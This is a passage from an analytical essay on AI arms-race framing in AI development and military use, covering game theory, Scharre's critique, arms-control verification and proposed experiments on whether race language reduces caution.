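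The worry that talk of an arms race could help cause one makes sense in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where expectations make no difference. Suppose such talk lowers a developer's estimate that its rival will keep its limits from 80% to 70%. In the two-developer stag hunt, that estimate is now below the 75% threshold, so the developer drops its own limits even though only its expectations have changed.

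Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that competition in military AI is not an arms race. An arms race normally means that rivals expand their arms unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the battleship, and much of what armies do with it, such as planning maintenance, does not directly threaten anyone. Scharre still warns that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to deploy systems they have not tested properly.

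The argument about spending depends on budgets, which can change, and the Pentagon now calls military AI a race. But calling it a race does not settle how to respond. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the problem is one of trust, that is a reason to seek reassurance rather than speed up.

The Soviet programme supports the view that ignoring competition is dangerous, since a state that relied on the 1972 convention alone would have misjudged its rival for nearly two decades. But a state can take competition seriously without joining it. The United States came to suspect that the Soviet Union was cheating and still concluded that it was better off without the weapons. Governments pay for inspections because they expect rivals to be tempted to cheat, and negotiators of an agreement to limit military AI would need to expect the same.

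Experiments could test whether the word "race" itself makes people less careful. All of Domingos and Han's players read that they were in a technological race, so their results cannot separate the effects of the description and the payoffs. Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the rules the same, and one model's share of unsafe moves ranged from 0% to about 33%. That model had failed a test of whether it understood the game, so the result is little evidence about people. A better test would give two groups of people the same payoffs and mention a race to only one group.
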